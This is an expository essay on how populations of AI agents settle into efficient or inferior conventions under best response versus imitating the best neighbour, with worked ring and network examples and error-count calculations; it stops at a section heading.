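# Copying the best neighbour: when populations of AI agents get stuck in inferior conventions, and how the frequency of copying matters

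## Conventions, copying and what counts as being locked in

A convention is a way of acting that each agent does best to follow as long as the others follow it. Driving on one side of the road is the usual example. Others, given in Young's *The Economics of Convention* (1996), are dress codes, the meanings of words and industrial standards. A group can settle on a poor convention as firmly as on a good one, because no member gains by being the only one to leave it. Software agents built on AI models face the same problem, and one way for them to learn with little effort is to copy whichever agent is scoring best. The questions are whether such copying can trap a whole population in a convention that leaves everyone worse off than another they could share, and whether copying more often makes the trap worse. The answers depend on what exactly "trap" and "often" mean.

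### Two message formats

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets one AI agent hand a task to another. Google published it in April 2025. Version 1.0, frozen in March 2026, broke compatibility with version 0.3 in several places (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). Teams upgrade at different times, so agents on the two versions meet. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a guide on a Google developer forum, reports tests of every pairing. An agent that accepted tasks in the 0.3 format could work for senders of both versions, because the 1.0 sending software translates to the older format. An agent upgraded to 1.0 with default settings could work only for 1.0 senders. When a 0.3 sender fetched the upgraded agent's description, the address was no longer in the expected place, and the sender stopped with an error before sending any messages.

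Suppose an agent earns by the tasks it accepts. The old format is the safe choice because it works with any caller, while the success of the new format depends on what the other agents are running. If a job also goes better when both sides use the new format, the agents are playing a coordination game, in which each player wants to match the other but one way of matching earns more.

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi (2021), in *When are efficient conventions selected in networks?*, ran more than a million simulations of a game with this structure. Their payoffs are the running example from here on, with P as the new format and R as the old one. Each cell shows what an agent earns from one game.

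| | Partner plays P | Partner plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays P | 1 | 0 |
| Agent plays R | 0.5 | 0.7 |

These payoffs are assumed, not measured from A2A traffic. If everyone plays P, an agent that switches to R alone lowers its payoff from 1 to 0.5. If everyone plays R, an agent that switches to P alone lowers its payoff from 0.7 to 0. So all-P and all-R are both conventions. All-P is the efficient (or payoff-dominant) convention because it pays everyone most. All-R is an inferior convention because it is stable but pays everyone less.

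How many others must play P before P is worth playing? Let *x* be the share of an agent's partners who play P. Then:

- P earns 1 × *x* + 0 × (1 − *x*) = *x* on average.
- R earns 0.5 × *x* + 0.7 × (1 − *x*) = 0.7 − 0.2*x* on average.

P gives a higher payoff than R when *x* > 0.7 − 0.2*x*, or *x* > 0.7/1.2, which is about 58%. An agent that expects 55% of its partners to use the new format should therefore stay with the old one, even though a complete switch from R to P would raise everyone's payoff by more than 40%.

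The threshold is above one half, so R is the risk-dominant action, meaning that it earns more against a partner equally likely to choose either action (0.6, compared with 0.5 for P). The problems discussed below arise because P is the efficient action but R is the safer one. There is much less to worry about when the efficient action is also risk-dominant.

This game may not fit a real system, because agents may have a third action. An operator can set up a 1.0 agent to advertise both versions, which largely removes the need to bet on one. That setting is off by default, so the two-action game still describes a population in which nobody has turned it on, or in which supporting both formats is too burdensome.

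The other caution is that calling a convention "inferior" requires measured payoffs. Most agent systems exchange tool descriptions and results in JSON, a general-purpose text format that uses many tokens (the units of text that language models process) on quotation marks and braces. Kutschka and Geiger (2026), in *Notation Matters*, tested two more compact formats on five open-weight models and four benchmarks. TRON cut token use by up to 27%, but its accuracy ranged from 3 points above JSON's to 14 points below, depending on the model. TOON cut token use by up to 18% and lowered accuracy by up to 9 points, and in longer tasks its parsing failures caused extra rounds of reasoning, which offset some of the savings. On these figures, JSON is not clearly inferior. Part of its lead, however, comes from already being the convention. Models read JSON well because their training text is full of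 it. A new format is tested on models that have hardly seen it, so the tests may understate how well it would perform if everyone used it. The running example ignores this complication and keeps the payoffs fixed.

### Who plays with whom, and who sees whom

Few agents deal with the entire population. A network records which agents each one plays with, called its interaction neighbourhood. To model copying, it must also record whose actions and scores each agent can see, called its information neighbourhood. *Learning and coordinating in a multilayer network* (2014) treats these as two separate networks over the same individuals, one for playing and one for learning.

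The agents an agent interacts with can differ greatly from those it has information about. *Imitation and the Role of Information in Overcoming Coordination Failures* (Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer, 2010) gives the example of a firm whose programmers work with each other and hardly ever with the marketing department, but may still hear how marketing is doing from an employee-of-the-month award or talk in the coffee room. A public leaderboard would give AI agents the same kind of information. An agent might exchange messages with four others but see the scores of four hundred. The reverse also occurs, when an agent deals with many partners but can see inside only a few.

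The theory often places agents on a ring, which makes it easy to define whom each agent plays with and whom it sees. In the model of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, each agent may play with the *k* nearest agents on either side, and it sees itself and the *m* nearest on either side. An agent's score is its average payoff per game, so having more partners does not in itself raise the score.

### Rules for changing one's action

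An agent that follows best response chooses the action with the highest payoff against its neighbours' current actions. In the running example, it plays P if more than 58% of its neighbours play P, and otherwise plays R. The agent has to know the payoff table to apply this rule.

An agent that follows the "imitate the best" rule compares the scores of all agents in its information neighbourhood, including its own, and adopts the action that earned the highest score. It doesn't need a payoff table or an understanding of why the action worked. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer think this rule is reasonable when agents do not properly understand the game, lack computing capacity or want to spend less effort on deciding. Under proportional imitation, a gentler rule, the agent copies a better-scoring agent with a probability that grows with the difference in score, so it seldom copies one that scores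 only slightly higher.

In some models, agents copy the action with the highest average score rather than the action of the single highest scorer. Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, gives a three-player example in which the two rules lead to different choices. Two players use the same action and score 1 and 0, an average of one half, while the third uses another action and scores two thirds. Under the averaging rule, the player who scored 1 switches to the action that scored two thirds. In what follows, "imitate the best" means copying the single highest scorer.

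A small example shows how much best response and copying can differ. Twenty agents sit on a ring, and each plays its two immediate neighbours. Three agents in a row play P and the other seventeen play R. Agent X is an R-player right beside the group of three, so one of its neighbours plays P and the other plays R. X averages 0.6 by playing R and would average 0.5 by playing P, so under best response it keeps playing R.

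Suppose instead that X copies the best and sees only its two immediate neighbours. The P-player next door has one P neighbour and one R neighbour (X itself) and scores 0.5. The R-player on the other side scores 0.7, so X stays with R. If X can see two places in each direction, with the same payoffs and positions, it also sees the middle member of the P group. Both of that agent's games pay 1, so X switches to P.

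The switch also lowers X's score from 0.6 to 0.5, because its neighbours do not change their actions in that round. An agent that copies the top earner takes over the action without the surroundings that made it successful. *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations* (2022) describes a cautious variant, rational imitation, in which an agent copies the highest earner only if the change would not lower its own payoff. Under this rule, X would not have switched.

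Results for one update rule therefore do not carry over to another. *Evolutionary games on multilayer networks* (2022) treats the update rule as being as important as the payoffs in determining where a population ends up. Anyone judging a real system needs to know which rule its agents follow before applying a theorem to it.

### Three meanings of lock-in

Lock-in broadly means staying in a convention although a better one exists. People who say a population is locked in may mean any of three things, and one can be true of a population without the others being true.

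A state is absorbing if a population that enters it can never leave under the rule its agents follow. Under pure copying, every uniform population is in an absorbing state, because agents can only copy actions they see. This is true of all-R, of all-P, and even of a population that shares an action nobody would knowingly choose. So copying cannot get a population out of all-R, but this is almost no evidence of how strong the convention is. Mixed populations can freeze too. On the ring of twenty, if every agent sees only its immediate neighbours, the three P-players and seventeen R-players keep their actions indefinitely.

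**The population leaves only after a very long wait.** Real agents sometimes break their rule because they malfunction, experiment, or are new and don't know what the others do. Models represent all of this as a small probability of error, and once errors are possible, no state lasts forever. When everyone plays everyone and agents use best response, an agent will leave R only after errors have moved more than 58% of its partners to P. If those errors have to coincide, that means about six in a population of ten and nearly 600 in a population of a thousand. Weidenholzer gives the familiar example of the QWERTY keyboard, which has so many users that independent deviations are very unlikely to dislodge it within any reasonable time. Ellison (1993) found in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that what people play in large populations of this kind depends largely on history.

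Whether a convention counts as locked in depends on how long the system will run. One that would last ten million rounds is effectively permanent in a system that will run for ten thousand.

**The state is the one favoured in the long run when errors are rare.** *Social Coordination and Social Change* (Young, 1996) calls a state stochastically stable if the share of time the process spends in it over an endless run does not also shrink towards zero as the probability of error does. Whether all-P or all-R is stochastically stable in the running example depends on the rule and the network, and best response tends to favour the risk-dominant R.

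This last sense concerns the share of time a population spends in each convention, not how long it takes to leave one. A population might stay in all-R for longer than anyone will ever run it, even though all-P is the stochastically stable state. In another population, agents might escape from R quite often but keep falling back into it, so that R is stochastically stable even though no single spell in it lasts long. The first case calls for one well-organised push to P. In the second, a push helps only temporarily, and someone has to change the payoffs, the network or the rule.

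### Three meanings of copying more often

"Update frequency" is just as slippery. It can refer to three quantities, and the effect on lock-in can differ for each of them.

Games per copy is the average number of games behind each agent's score at the moment of copying. In the simulations of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, agents can revise after every round, based on that round's scores. Each possible pairing takes place with a set probability, so an agent with ten possible partners and a probability of one half has about five games behind its score. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) sets the number more directly. In its model of 512 users running AI assistants, every assistant plays four games before the less successful users imitate the language model and general attitude chosen by more successful peers. Fewer games make scores noisier, and the noise affects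 the two actions differently, since one lucky meeting of two P-players yields a perfect score of 1 that an average over more games would dilute.

The share of agents that revise at once is a different quantity. In some models every agent revises in every round, and in others exactly one does. Models with inertia fall in between. Inertia is the chance that an agent gets no opportunity to revise in a given round, so with inertia of 0.1, nine agents in ten revise on average. Simultaneous revision can produce behaviour that staggered revision rules out. Suppose agents on a ring, each with two neighbours, alternate P, R, P, R all the way round and all use best response. Every P-player faces two R-players and switches to R, and every R-player faces two P-players and switches to P, so the agents keep switching back and forth forever. With a little inertia, as Weidenholzer notes for this kind of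 cycle, some agent eventually fails to switch and the pattern breaks.

Another factor is how much an agent learns on its own between copies. In the running example agents do no such learning, and their actions change only when they revise or err. Agents that are still in training do change between copies. What they learn from their own payoffs may pull them towards a best response to their neighbours, while copying pulls them towards the top scorer's action. For agents built on language models, learning from peers can also leave fewer tokens for their own work. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), such agents share procedures that they can revise, and each divides a single token budget between learning from peers and acting. When the language models themselves decided how to learn from peers, populations did no better than independent learners that used the same number of tokens.

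In practice, one change often affects several of these. Suppose an operator has agents copy after every ten games instead of every hundred. This cuts games per copy by a factor of ten and, if the agents also train on each game, cuts their own learning between copies by the same factor. The share of agents that revise at the same time does not change. If the games continue at the same pace, there are ten times as many rounds of copying per day, so a convention may collapse in less time even though it survives the same number of rounds.

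## What happens when agents respond to their neighbours instead of copying them

Most theory about how conventions form concerns agents that follow best response. These agents also get stuck in inferior conventions, so finding a population of copiers stuck in one does not show that copying is the cause. Copying therefore has to be compared with the results for best response.

### Counting errors

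The standard model is the "adaptive play" of Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*. For a two-player game, one period runs as follows:

1. Chance picks two agents from a large population to play.
2. Each looks at a random sample of what other agents did in recent games.
3. Each plays the best response to its own sample.
4. Now and then an agent does something else, by mistake or as an experiment.

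Without the fourth step, play in a coordination game almost surely settles into one convention and stays there. The fourth step makes the population occasionally jump from one convention to another. Young proved that as errors become very rare, the population typically spends almost all of its time in one convention, and showed how to compute which one.

In a game with two conventions, the stochastically stable one is the convention that takes more errors to leave. If each error has probability ε, a jump that needs *m* errors has a probability of roughly ε to the power *m*. Suppose one convention takes three errors to leave and the other takes five. The five-error jump is about 10,000 times less likely than the three-error jump when ε is 1 in 100, and about a million times less likely when ε is 1 in 1,000. As ε shrinks, this gap outweighs every other factor, such as the number of different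 ways the errors could happen.

The running example is easiest to count in a slightly simpler process than Young's. Let 100 agents all play each other, with one randomly chosen agent revising at a time and responding to what the whole population is doing. P is the best response when more than 58.3% of agents play it. Starting from all-R, 59 agents have to err before P becomes the best response. Starting from all-P, 42 errors are enough, because they leave only 58 agents playing P. So all-R is stochastically stable, although it pays everyone 0.7 instead of 1. A general formula for this process in Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, gives the same two numbers. (If agents leave themselves out when they look at the population, the counts are 58 and 42.)

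In this process, the population is in all-R ((1 − ε)/ε)¹⁷ times as often as in all-P, where the exponent is the difference of 17 errors. Even if agents err in one revision out of ten, a high rate, the population is in all-R about 17 quadrillion times as often.

With a hundred agents, though, this would take too long for anyone to observe. At the same error rate, a population that starts in all-R takes about 8 × 10³² revisions on average to reach the point where P becomes the best response. One that starts in all-P takes about 5 × 10¹⁶ revisions to reach the point where R does. If every agent revised once a second, the shorter of these waits would last about 16 million years, so a hundred agents that start with the efficient convention will keep it for as long as anyone runs them. With ten agents, leaving all-R takes only about 15,000 revisions. Because waits grow so quickly with population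 size, Ellison concludes that history largely determines play in large populations where everyone meets everyone.

Weidenholzer lists two further objections to this kind of model. One, due to Bergin and Lipman, is that the prediction depends on how errors arise. The count above assumes that agents err equally often in both conventions, but they might well experiment more when they earn 0.7 than when they earn 1. If they erred in 10% of revisions while R was the best response and in fewer than about 4% while P was, all-P would be the favoured convention in the running example. Errors may also depend on how much payoff they lose. *Adaptive Play by Idiosyncratic Agents* (Myatt and Wallace, 2002) puts the noise into agents' payoffs instead of their actions, so that agents are more likely to make a mistake that loses little than one that loses a lot. Logit choice, a common formula for such behaviour,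 weights each error by the payoff it gives up. By that measure, leaving all-R means giving up about 21 and leaving all-P about 11, so the running example still favours R, and by a wider relative margin.

The other objection, from Kim and Wong, concerns actions that no sensible agent would choose. Suppose there is a third action, Z, that is always worse than the alternatives, and that P earns 100 against Z. In a population of 100 playing R, a single agent that plays Z by mistake raises the average payoff of P above 1, and everybody else then wants to switch to P. One error is now enough, whereas without Z it took 59. Real agents have many useless actions available, so an error count based on a two-by-two table needs some care.

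### Best response on a ring

Ellison's 1993 model avoids the long wait by changing who plays with whom. Suppose the 100 agents are on a ring, each plays only its two immediate neighbours, and all start at P. Two adjacent agents then switch to R by mistake.

- Each of the two has one neighbour playing R and one playing P. R earns 0.6 on average against that pair and P would earn 0.5, so both agents stay with R.
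- The P-player just outside the pair also has one neighbour of each kind. It makes the same comparison and switches to R at its next revision.
- The next agent along is then in the same position, and so on round the ring.

Agents inside the block have two R neighbours, so they have no reason to switch, and the block shrinks only through new errors. If everyone revises in every round, the block grows by two agents a round and fills the ring in 49 rounds. The switch to R takes two errors here, compared with 42 when everyone plays everyone.

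P doesn't spread in the same way. Two adjacent P-players in a ring of R-players also have one neighbour of each kind, so by the same comparison they switch to R. A block of P-players of any length shrinks from its ends until none are left. R spreads because an agent at the edge of a block faces half P and half R, and the risk-dominant action does better against that mixture. Larger neighbourhoods don't change this. If each agent plays *k* agents on either side, *k* + 1 adjacent R-players are enough to start the spread.

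Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, proved a general version for agents that revise one at a time in random order and make no errors after the start. On a line, two neighbouring players of the risk-dominant action are always enough for it to spread. A single player is enough two times out of three, and fails only if it revises before either of its neighbours and goes back to P. On a square grid, where each agent has four neighbours, two adjacent players are certain to spread the action only if it is worth playing when one neighbour in four plays it. R in the running example needs two in four, so two adjacent players are not enough to guarantee that it spreads on a grid.

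The time a ring takes to change from P to R does not depend on its size, because a larger ring has more agents to convert but also proportionally more places where a block can start. If agents err in 1% of revisions, a rough calculation shows half the agents playing R after about ten rounds and about 95% after about twenty, whether the ring has a thousand agents or a million. A round here is the time in which each agent revises once on average. Because the change is fast even in large populations, Ellison thought it reasonable to expect evolutionary forces, and not history, to determine play when agents have small sets of neighbours. According to Weidenholzer, large populations with local interaction also avoid the other two objections. On a large ring, for example, an agent that plays Z by mistake leads only its neighbours to switch to P, and R soon spreads back from the rest of the ring.

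Once the change has begun, it spreads more slowly with local interaction. When everyone plays everyone, switching becomes every agent's best response as soon as the population passes the tipping point. On the ring, agents switch only when the block reaches them. Blume found that convergence is faster with global interaction than with local interaction in a model without errors. This does not conflict with Ellison's result, because Ellison's waiting time includes the wait for enough errors to start the change, which accounts for nearly all of the waiting time in a large population.

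People in laboratory experiments have behaved much as the ring model predicts. In Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus (1998), *Coordination and local interaction*, subjects repeatedly played a three-player coordination game. Fixed groups quickly settled on the payoff-dominant convention, while subjects who played with their neighbours around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant one. A follow-up, *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures*, again found less coordination on the payoff-dominant convention around a circle than in closed groups. The size of the neighbourhood on the circle made no difference in the long run. The results for fixed groups fit the theory less well, because error counting favours the risk-dominant convention in small closed groups too, and small groups do not take long to leave a convention. Perhaps people in a group of three look further ahead than best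 responders do, and play the efficient action in the hope that the other two will follow.

### The radius and coradius test

Working through every possible sequence of errors to find the stochastically stable state is impractical on most networks. Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction*, gave a shortcut that needs only two numbers for a convention. The radius is the smallest number of errors after which best response might lead the population away from the convention. The coradius is the number of errors needed to reach the convention from the worst possible starting point. If the radius is larger than the coradius, leaving the convention takes more errors than returning to it from anywhere, and the convention is the only stochastically stable state.

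For all-R on the ring of 100, the coradius is 1, because a single R-player has a chance of taking over. The radius is 50. An R-player switches to P only if both of its neighbours play P, so two adjacent R-players never switch. Errors must therefore put a P-player in at least one of every two adjacent places. Even then, P takes over only if the agents revise in a lucky order.

| 100 agents, running example | Errors needed to leave all-R | Errors needed to leave all-P |
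|---|---|---|
| Everyone plays everyone | 59 | 42 |
| Ring, two neighbours each | 50 | 1 |

R passes the test in both rows, so the population ends up at R in either case. In the lower row it gets there quickly, and if an operator restores P, the population will soon return to R.

If the radius is larger than the coradius, the expected wait to reach the convention also grows no faster than 1/ε raised to the power of the coradius. That bound is often too pessimistic, because a change that needs many errors may not need them all at once. Suppose a jump takes six errors and ε is 1%. If the errors have to coincide, the wait is of the order of 10¹² periods. If the population can come to rest after the third error, and would need three more to go either forward or back, the wait is nearer 10⁶. Ellison's "modified coradius" subtracts a correction for such resting places, and the correction is larger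 when they are harder to leave.

On a square grid, where each agent has four neighbours, agents in the running example play R if at least two of their neighbours do. A two-by-two square of R-players in a population of P-players persists because each member has two R neighbours, but it doesn't grow because each agent outside it has at most one. If one agent bordering the square plays R by mistake, the agent next to it that also borders the square now has two R neighbours and switches, forming a two-by-three rectangle. Each further row or column takes one more error. These errors can be years apart, as long as a chance run of mistaken switches to P doesn't wear the rectangle away in the meantime.

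### Which networks are slow

Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, used tools from the physics of magnets to study how long noisy best response takes to reach the risk-dominant convention on a network of any shape. They showed that the number of partners each agent has is not the main factor, although the ring might suggest that agents with few partners change conventions quickly and agents with many partners slowly.

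Their measure, roughly, tracks the agents as they convert from P to R one at a time, in the most favourable order. At each stage, its value is the number of links between converted and unconverted agents, minus a credit for each converted agent. The credit depends on how strongly the payoffs favour R. The highest value along the way is the barrier. The waiting time grows exponentially with the barrier of the part of the network that is hardest to convert.

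On the ring with two neighbours each, a converted stretch has two links to the outside however long it gets, so the barrier stays the same as the population grows. The same is true of grids, and of any network where agents have positions in space, where only so many agents fit into a given area, and where links reach only a limited distance. In a random network, any sizeable set of agents has links to the outside in proportion to its size, so a new R group is surrounded by P-players. The barrier then grows in proportion to the population, and the waiting time grows exponentially. With the payoffs of the running example, this happens on random networks in which every agent has three or more partners. A population in which everyone has four partners can therefore change conventions quickly on a grid but practically never on a random network.

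Montanari and Saberi also considered networks between these extremes, grids where every agent has several long-range links. If distant links are common enough, R spreads as slowly as on a random network. If long-range links become rare quickly enough as distance increases, R spreads through most of the population, but small, tightly connected groups hold out at the end.

*Contagion and the Emergence of Convention in Small Worlds* (Cartwright, 2004) found that a risk-dominant action can still spread easily in some networks with shortcuts. Cartwright simulated 1,000 agents with an average of ten partners each, starting from a ring and rewiring a share of the links at random. The simulations measured how large a cluster of agents playing the risk-dominant action had to be for it to spread to more than half the population by best response alone. With 1% to 10% of links rewired, most agents are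 only a few steps apart, but neighbours still have many partners in common. The action spread about as easily in these networks as in the plain ring, unless agents were nearly indifferent between the two actions. The overlap between neighbourhoods made this spread easy, and short paths did not prevent it. This result is compatible with Montanari and Saberi's because only a few links are random in Cartwright's networks, while every agent in Montanari and Saberi's networks has long-range links.

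The exception for nearly indifferent agents may apply to the running example. R is worth playing when about 42% of partners play it, so an agent with ten partners needs five of them to play it, because 4.2 rounds up. Five is also the most that a risk-dominant action can require with that many partners. Cartwright notes that this rounded-up share matters, not the exact threshold. There is also no agreed single network statistic for predicting the outcome. *Behavioral alignment in social networks* identifies average path length as a good indicator of how best response plays out on complex networks, while Cartwright's evidence on tipping suggests clustering. For a particular system, it is safer to simulate the actual network.

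All of this assumes that agents cannot choose their partners. If they can, best response may lead to the efficient convention. In several models that Weidenholzer surveys, agents can move between locations as well as change their action. An R-player's neighbours then need not switch to R, because they can move to a place where everyone plays P. If some agents cannot move, they may be left playing R while the others play P.

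### Agents that like or dislike risk

So far each agent has cared only about its average payoff. Two papers from 2026 study agents that also care about how uncertain the payoff is, a preference that a designer of artificial agents could in principle control. In Mohammadi and colleagues' model, agents value an uncertain payoff *Z* as (1/β) log E[exp(β*Z*)], a standard formula called the entropic risk measure. For small β, this is close to the average payoff plus β/2 times the payoff's variance. Agents with a positive β are therefore risk-seeking and put extra weight on good outcomes, agents with a negative β are risk-averse, and β = 0 gives ordinary best response.

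Changing β moves the share of P-players at which P becomes worth playing, and with it the error counts. For the running example with 100 agents all playing each other, their formula gives:

| Shared risk attitude | P worth playing above | Errors to leave all-R | Errors to leave all-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = −1 (risk-averse) | 68% | 68 | 33 |
| β = 0 (neutral) | 58% | 59 | 42 |
| β = 2 (risk-seeking) | 40% | 40 | 61 |

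The stochastically stable convention changes from R to P at a β of about 0.86. An agent with this moderate taste for risk would value an even chance of 1 or nothing as highly as a certain 0.60. Mohammadi and colleagues proved that there is always one such crossover point when the efficient convention and the one with the better worst case differ. They also proved that the same pattern holds under logit choice, though the crossover may differ. If the same convention is efficient and has the better worst case, it is stochastically stable whatever the agents' attitude to risk.

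Real populations will be mixed, and Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026), in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, found that a mixture can do worse than either convention. In their example, everyone earns 4 under the efficient convention and 2 under the risk-dominant one. When two agents play different actions, the one playing the efficient action gets 0 and the other gets 3. Thirty of the 100 agents are strongly risk-seeking and 70 are mildly risk-averse. The stochastically stable state is a split in which the 30 play the efficient action and the 70 play the risk-dominant one. Moving from the risk-dominant convention to the split takes 3 errors, and moving back takes 28. Moving from the efficient convention to the split takes 13 errors, and moving back takes 58. The average payoff in the split is 1.97, slightly less than the 2 that everyone would earn under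 the risk-dominant convention, and every agent would prefer the efficient convention by its own valuation.

A lasting split needs two groups with very different thresholds. In the running example, if most agents were neutral, the others would need a β above about 8, which means valuing an even chance of 1 or nothing at more than 0.9. But the payoff calculation applies to any population partway through a change, whatever the cause. When the share of P-players is *x*, the average payoff is 1.2*x*² − 0.9*x* + 0.7. It falls from 0.7 to a low of 0.53 when 37.5% play P, and returns to 0.7 only when 75% do. An operator who upgrades half the agents to P and then stops lowers the average payoff from 0.7 to 0.55.

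The same paper calculates how many agents a planner would have to make more risk-seeking to change the winner. In the running example with neutral agents, the planner would have to give 18 of the 100 agents β = 2. Leaving all-R then takes 41 errors, while leaving all-P still takes 42. Once 41 of the ordinary agents have switched to P by error, the 18 find P worth playing and join them, which makes 59, and everyone else follows. Changing fewer than 17 agents would not work even if they were made more risk-seeking than this, because too many ordinary agents would remain. If the planner adds new risk-seeking agents instead of changing existing ones, about 20 are needed, because all the ordinary agents remain.

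Forty-one errors is still far too many to wait for. Mohammadi and colleagues say they give no guarantee about time, and in a population where everyone plays everyone, changing the favoured convention this way would have no visible effect on agents that already share R. On a ring, the change could have a quick effect. The argument for the ring depends only on what an agent does when half its neighbours play P, so if all agents had β = 2 and met one randomly chosen neighbour at a time, P would be the action that spreads from two adjacent players.

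With neutral agents, R spreads. Best-responding agents on a ring or a grid are therefore unlikely to get stuck forever in one convention through an accident of history, but they may well drift to R, the safer convention, even if they start with P, the better one. In the running example, each agent that gives up P is choosing correctly given its neighbours, but together they go from earning 1 to earning 0.7.

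## Working out what copying the best neighbour does on a given network

On a ring where best-responding agents drift to R, agents that copy the highest scorer they can see may instead all end up at P, or settle into a mix of the two conventions. The outcome depends on the payoffs, on how far away an agent's partners can be and on how far it can see, and for simple networks it can be worked out with a little arithmetic.

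### The border calculation

An agent that sees only its own action has nothing else to copy. Without errors, then, actions change only near a border between P-players and R-players, so it is enough to find out which way the border moves:

1. Put a long block of P next to a long block of R.
2. Work out the average score of each agent near the border.
3. For each of these agents, find the highest score it can see, its own included, and note which action earned it.
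4. Change the actions accordingly and check whether the border has moved.

On a ring, the running example gives these scores, counting outwards from the border on each side:

| Each agent plays | 3rd P | 2nd P | Border P | Border R | 2nd R | 3rd R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one neighbour on either side | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| two neighbours on either side | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.7 |

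The top row matches the ring of twenty discussed earlier, where both blocks freeze if agents see only their two adjacent neighbours. If they see two places in each direction, the R-player at the border copies the second P-player. The only P-player that the next R-player can see is the one at the border, whose payoff is 0.5, so it keeps R until it is at the border itself. P therefore advances by one place a round at each end of the block.

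If agents both see and play with neighbours up to two places away in each direction, the second P-player from the border earns only 0.75, because one of its four partners is across the border. This is still more than the 0.7 earned by the best R-player in view, so the R-player at the border switches and P advances. If R-players whose partners all play R earned 0.8 instead of 0.7, neither block would grow.

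To get started, a block of P needs a member that outscores every R-player in view. When agents play only their adjacent neighbours, three P-players in a row are enough, because the middle one earns 1. Two in a row earn 0.5 each, see R-players earning more, and switch to R. When agents play the two nearest agents on each side, a block needs four P-players, because the middle two then earn 0.75 each, while three in a row would earn only 0.5 each.

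These block sizes also give the error counts. For a ring of 100:

| Plays on either side | Sees on either side | Errors to leave all-R | Errors to leave all-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | at least 34 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | at least 25 |

In the middle row, any three adjacent P-players are enough to restore P to the whole ring, so to eliminate P, errors must put at least one R-player in every group of three adjacent players. Under best response on the same ring, it took one error to leave all-P and 50 to leave all-R.

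The top row is the bad case. Two adjacent R-players in a population of P keep playing R, because each earns 0.6 and the P-players beside them earn 0.5. A lone R-player ties with its neighbours at 0.5, and the error count assumes that it then picks at random and eventually returns to P. Once both conventions are present, a single error by an agent at the border can move the border one place in either direction, so the population can reach either convention one error at a time. R has the advantage because two errors are enough to establish it, while P needs three. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2006), in *Imitation, local interactions, and efficiency*, proved that the risk-dominant convention is the only stochastically stable one in this case.

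Agents who see only their immediate neighbours can even end up with a convention that is neither efficient nor risk-dominant. *Imitation, local interaction, and efficiency* (Chen, Chow and Wu, 2012) uses the same model but assumes that the risk-dominant convention is also the efficient one. When agents played with and saw only their immediate neighbours, the other convention could still emerge in the long run, and so could some mixtures of the two.

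Even where P is favoured, a small population may take a long time to reach it. Suppose everyone revises in every round and errs 1% of the time. On a ring of 100 agents who play neighbours one place away and see up to two places away, three adjacent errors occur about once in 10,000 rounds, and P then fills the ring in 49 rounds. If agents both play and see up to two places away, a suitable group of four errors takes over 300,000 rounds to appear. Larger rings have more places where a block can start, so with 100,000 agents the 10,000-round wait falls to about ten rounds, although P then needs more time to spread from each starting point.

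### Seeing further than one plays, and less far

When agents see further than they play, the R-player at the border switches to P in every game of this kind. Suppose each agent plays *k* neighbours on either side and sees *m*, with *m* larger than *k*. The R-player at the border can then see a P-player whose partners all play P, and that P-player earns the highest payoff in the game.

*Contagion and efficiency* (Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer, 2008) uses this to show that on any ring of more than (2*k* + 1)² agents, the efficient convention is the only stochastically stable one. The bound comes from comparing how many errors it takes to bring P in and to drive it out. Bringing P in takes at most 2*k* + 1 errors, because a block of that many P-players always contains one whose partners all play P. Driving P out takes at least one error in every separate stretch of 2*k* + 1 agents, and a ring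 of this size has at least 2*k* + 1 such stretches. The ring needs at least 10 agents when *k* = 1 and at least 442 when *k* = 10. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the result may also hold on smaller rings.

When agents see exactly as far as they play, the outcome depends on the payoffs. The best P-player that the border R can see has one partner who plays R and 2*k* − 1 who play P. In the running example it earns 0.5 when *k* = 1, 0.75 when *k* = 2 and 0.9 when *k* = 5. This score approaches 1 as the neighbourhood grows, so whatever the payoffs, P advances once *k* is large enough. This is why the 2006 result favours P for large enough neighbourhoods, on rings of more than 4*k*² agents.

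Larger neighbourhoods do not help P if the population stays the same size. If all 100 agents play each other, every P-player earns the same, so a P block has no border and no sheltered interior. Copying then leads to the same switches as best response, and it takes the same 59 errors to leave all-R and 42 to leave all-P. Having many groups of partners that hardly overlap does help P.

Agents may also see less far than they play. For *m* no larger than *k*, the border calculation with the running payoffs gives:

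- P advances if *m* is greater than *k*/4 + 1.25.
- R advances if *m* is less than *k*/4 − 0.25.
- Otherwise both blocks freeze.

With ten partners on either side, P advances if agents see at least four places, both blocks freeze if they see three, and R advances if they see one or two. When agents see two places, for example, the highest P score visible to the P-player at the border is 0.6, while an R-player in view earns 0.61. The more successful P-players are too far inside their block for agents at the border to see. An operator who suspects that a population is drifting towards R could therefore change the outcome by publishing more scores, without altering the payoffs or the rule.

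Ille (2014), in *The dynamics of norms and conventions under local interactions and imitation*, found the same tendency in simulations on a grid. Starting from a random mixture, the population was more likely to end at R when agents played with others further away, especially if they could see only a short distance. But R also became more likely when both distances increased together, which seems to contradict the theorem for large neighbourhoods.

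The two results apply under different conditions. Ille ran the populations from a random start, without errors. When agents have many partners, each agent's first score is close to the average for its action. In the running example, with half the agents playing each action, that average is 0.5 for P and 0.6 for R. Most P-players therefore switch to R at once, and P recovers only if a large enough cluster of them survives. With the payoffs Ille simulated, the smallest cluster that could survive grew from 6 agents when agents played with and observed others within one step to 48 when they did so within four. Large populations did better because they were more likely to contain such a cluster. The theorem instead allows unlimited time for errors to produce one.

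### Networks that are not rings

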